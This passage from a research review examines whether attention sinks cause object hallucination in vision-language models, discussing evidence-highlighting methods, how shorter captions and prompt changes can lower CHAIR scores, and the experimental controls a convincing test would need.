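If sinks caused errors by drawing attention away from the evidence, models should attend less to the evidence when they answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. In the deeper layers, tokens in the marked region received much more attention than other image tokens, even when the answer was wrong.

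This does not rule out crowding out, because the region can receive more attention per token than the rest of the image and still get only a small share of the total. But in tests by Zhang, Martin and colleagues, forcing more attention onto the relevant object did not raise accuracy, so a lack of attention was probably not the main problem there either.

Liu and colleagues used the deep-layer attention to highlight evidence in the image. Their method averages the attention maps of the layers that locate evidence best, darkens the parts of the image that received little attention, and gives the model the new image. On four benchmarks about reading text in documents and photographs, this raised exact-match accuracy from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma-3-27B. The largest gain was 11.1 points on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but the map for that model came from Qwen2.5-VL,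 so this gain is weaker evidence that a model uses its own attention badly.

Before highlighting, the method smooths out any patch with more than ten times the attention of each of its neighbours. Leaving out this step lowered the score by 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues attribute these isolated peaks to patches that resemble the evidence, but some could be visual sinks. In that case the sinks would distort the map used for highlighting, much as they interfered with Zhang and colleagues' cropping method, without having caused the original error.

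The questions in these benchmarks are about things in the image, so the results apply more to misread details than to the invented objects that POPE and CHAIR count.

### How shorter captions improve CHAIR

CHAIR has a different weakness. A model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose a model names five objects per caption. The first three are always real, and the fourth and fifth each have a 20% chance of being false. The table shows what happens if the model stops earlier without getting any better at recognising objects.

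| Objects per caption | Real objects per caption | CHAIR-I (%) | CHAIR-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 8 | 36 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The example assumes that errors come late in a caption, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also found. But a shorter caption would improve CHAIR-S even if errors were spread evenly. If every object had an 8% chance of being false, cutting the caption from five objects to three would lower CHAIR-S from 34% to 22%, while CHAIR-I stayed at 8%.

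A method may lower its CHAIR score partly by shortening captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), the proposed method reduced CHAIR, but the average caption shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Giving every method the same maximum length did not solve this, because the proposed method still produced shorter captions within the limit. The paper calls a comparison at fully matched length, with human judges, the most important missing control.

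Changing the prompt alone can also lower hallucination scores substantially. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) added instructions meant to discourage hallucination and lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S from 59.1% to 45.1%, without changing the attention weights. That is a larger drop than OPERA achieved on the same model in its own tests.

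One proposed correction is to count hallucinated objects per 100 tokens, as *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does. This removes a shorter caption's advantage when errors are spread evenly, but not when they come late. In the example above, the rate per object falls from 8% to 5% to zero as the caption gets shorter, and the rate per token would fall likewise if each object took up the same number of tokens.

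Wording can affect CHAIR scores too. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B often mentions the colour orange, which CHAIR counts as an invented fruit. A method that made this model describe fewer colours would seem to reduce hallucination.

### The controls a convincing test needs

To show that sinks cause hallucination, a test needs four controls:

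- **An equal edit elsewhere.** Researchers should take the same amount of attention from random tokens that are not sinks, and send it to the same place.
- **Matched captions.** The captions being compared should have similar lengths and mention a similar share of the real objects. For yes/no questions, the equivalent is to report the share of yes answers.
- **Separate components.** If a method combines a sink edit with other changes, each part needs its own result.
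- **Current models.** The test should include models newer than LLaVA-1.5, because several of the effects shrink or disappear in them.

A study of another method, contrastive decoding, shows how much the first control can matter. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the method's correction with random noise of about the same size, and CHAIR scores stayed the same or improved. The original correction had raised the model's scores for hallucinated objects as often as it had lowered them. Most of the reported improvement in captions came from an accompanying rule that stops the model from choosing unlikely words, which makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

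*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for timing. Its method, which intervenes at selected steps, lowered CHAIR-S from 53.0% to 29.0%. A simpler rule that intervened equally often reached 30.5%, so the choice of steps accounted for only 1.5 of the 24 points. The captions also became about 9% shorter.

Studies of sinks include some of these controls. The table compares five of them.

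| Study | Comparison for the sink edit | Check on captions | Newer models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Reallocation* | None with ordinary text tokens | CHAIR at matched F1 | Qwen2-VL |
| Jung and colleagues | The same edit in reverse | CHAIR and F1 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
| Zhang, Martin and colleagues | Random direction, at one layer | No CHAIR | Qwen3-VL, Gemma-4 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | Random direction | CIDEr, no CHAIR | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 |
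| Zhu and colleagues | Other directions and a sink-only edit | No captions | Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3, InternVL3 |

None of these studies has all four controls. Matching F1, as *Attention Reallocation* does, is better than reporting CHAIR alone, but two sets of captions can have the same F1 even if one mentions fewer real objects and makes fewer mistakes.

Tests of individual components are more common. *Look Clearly Before Answering* and *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* both report what their sink edits contribute beyond their other changes.

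Most studies that report large reductions in CHAIR did not test an equal edit to tokens that are not sinks. The studies that compared their edits with random directions on newer models mostly found little change in accuracy, but none measured CHAIR. The most useful next experiment would run AttnReal on a newer model such as Qwen3-VL, include a control that takes the same amount of attention from ordinary words, and compare captions of the same length and recall.
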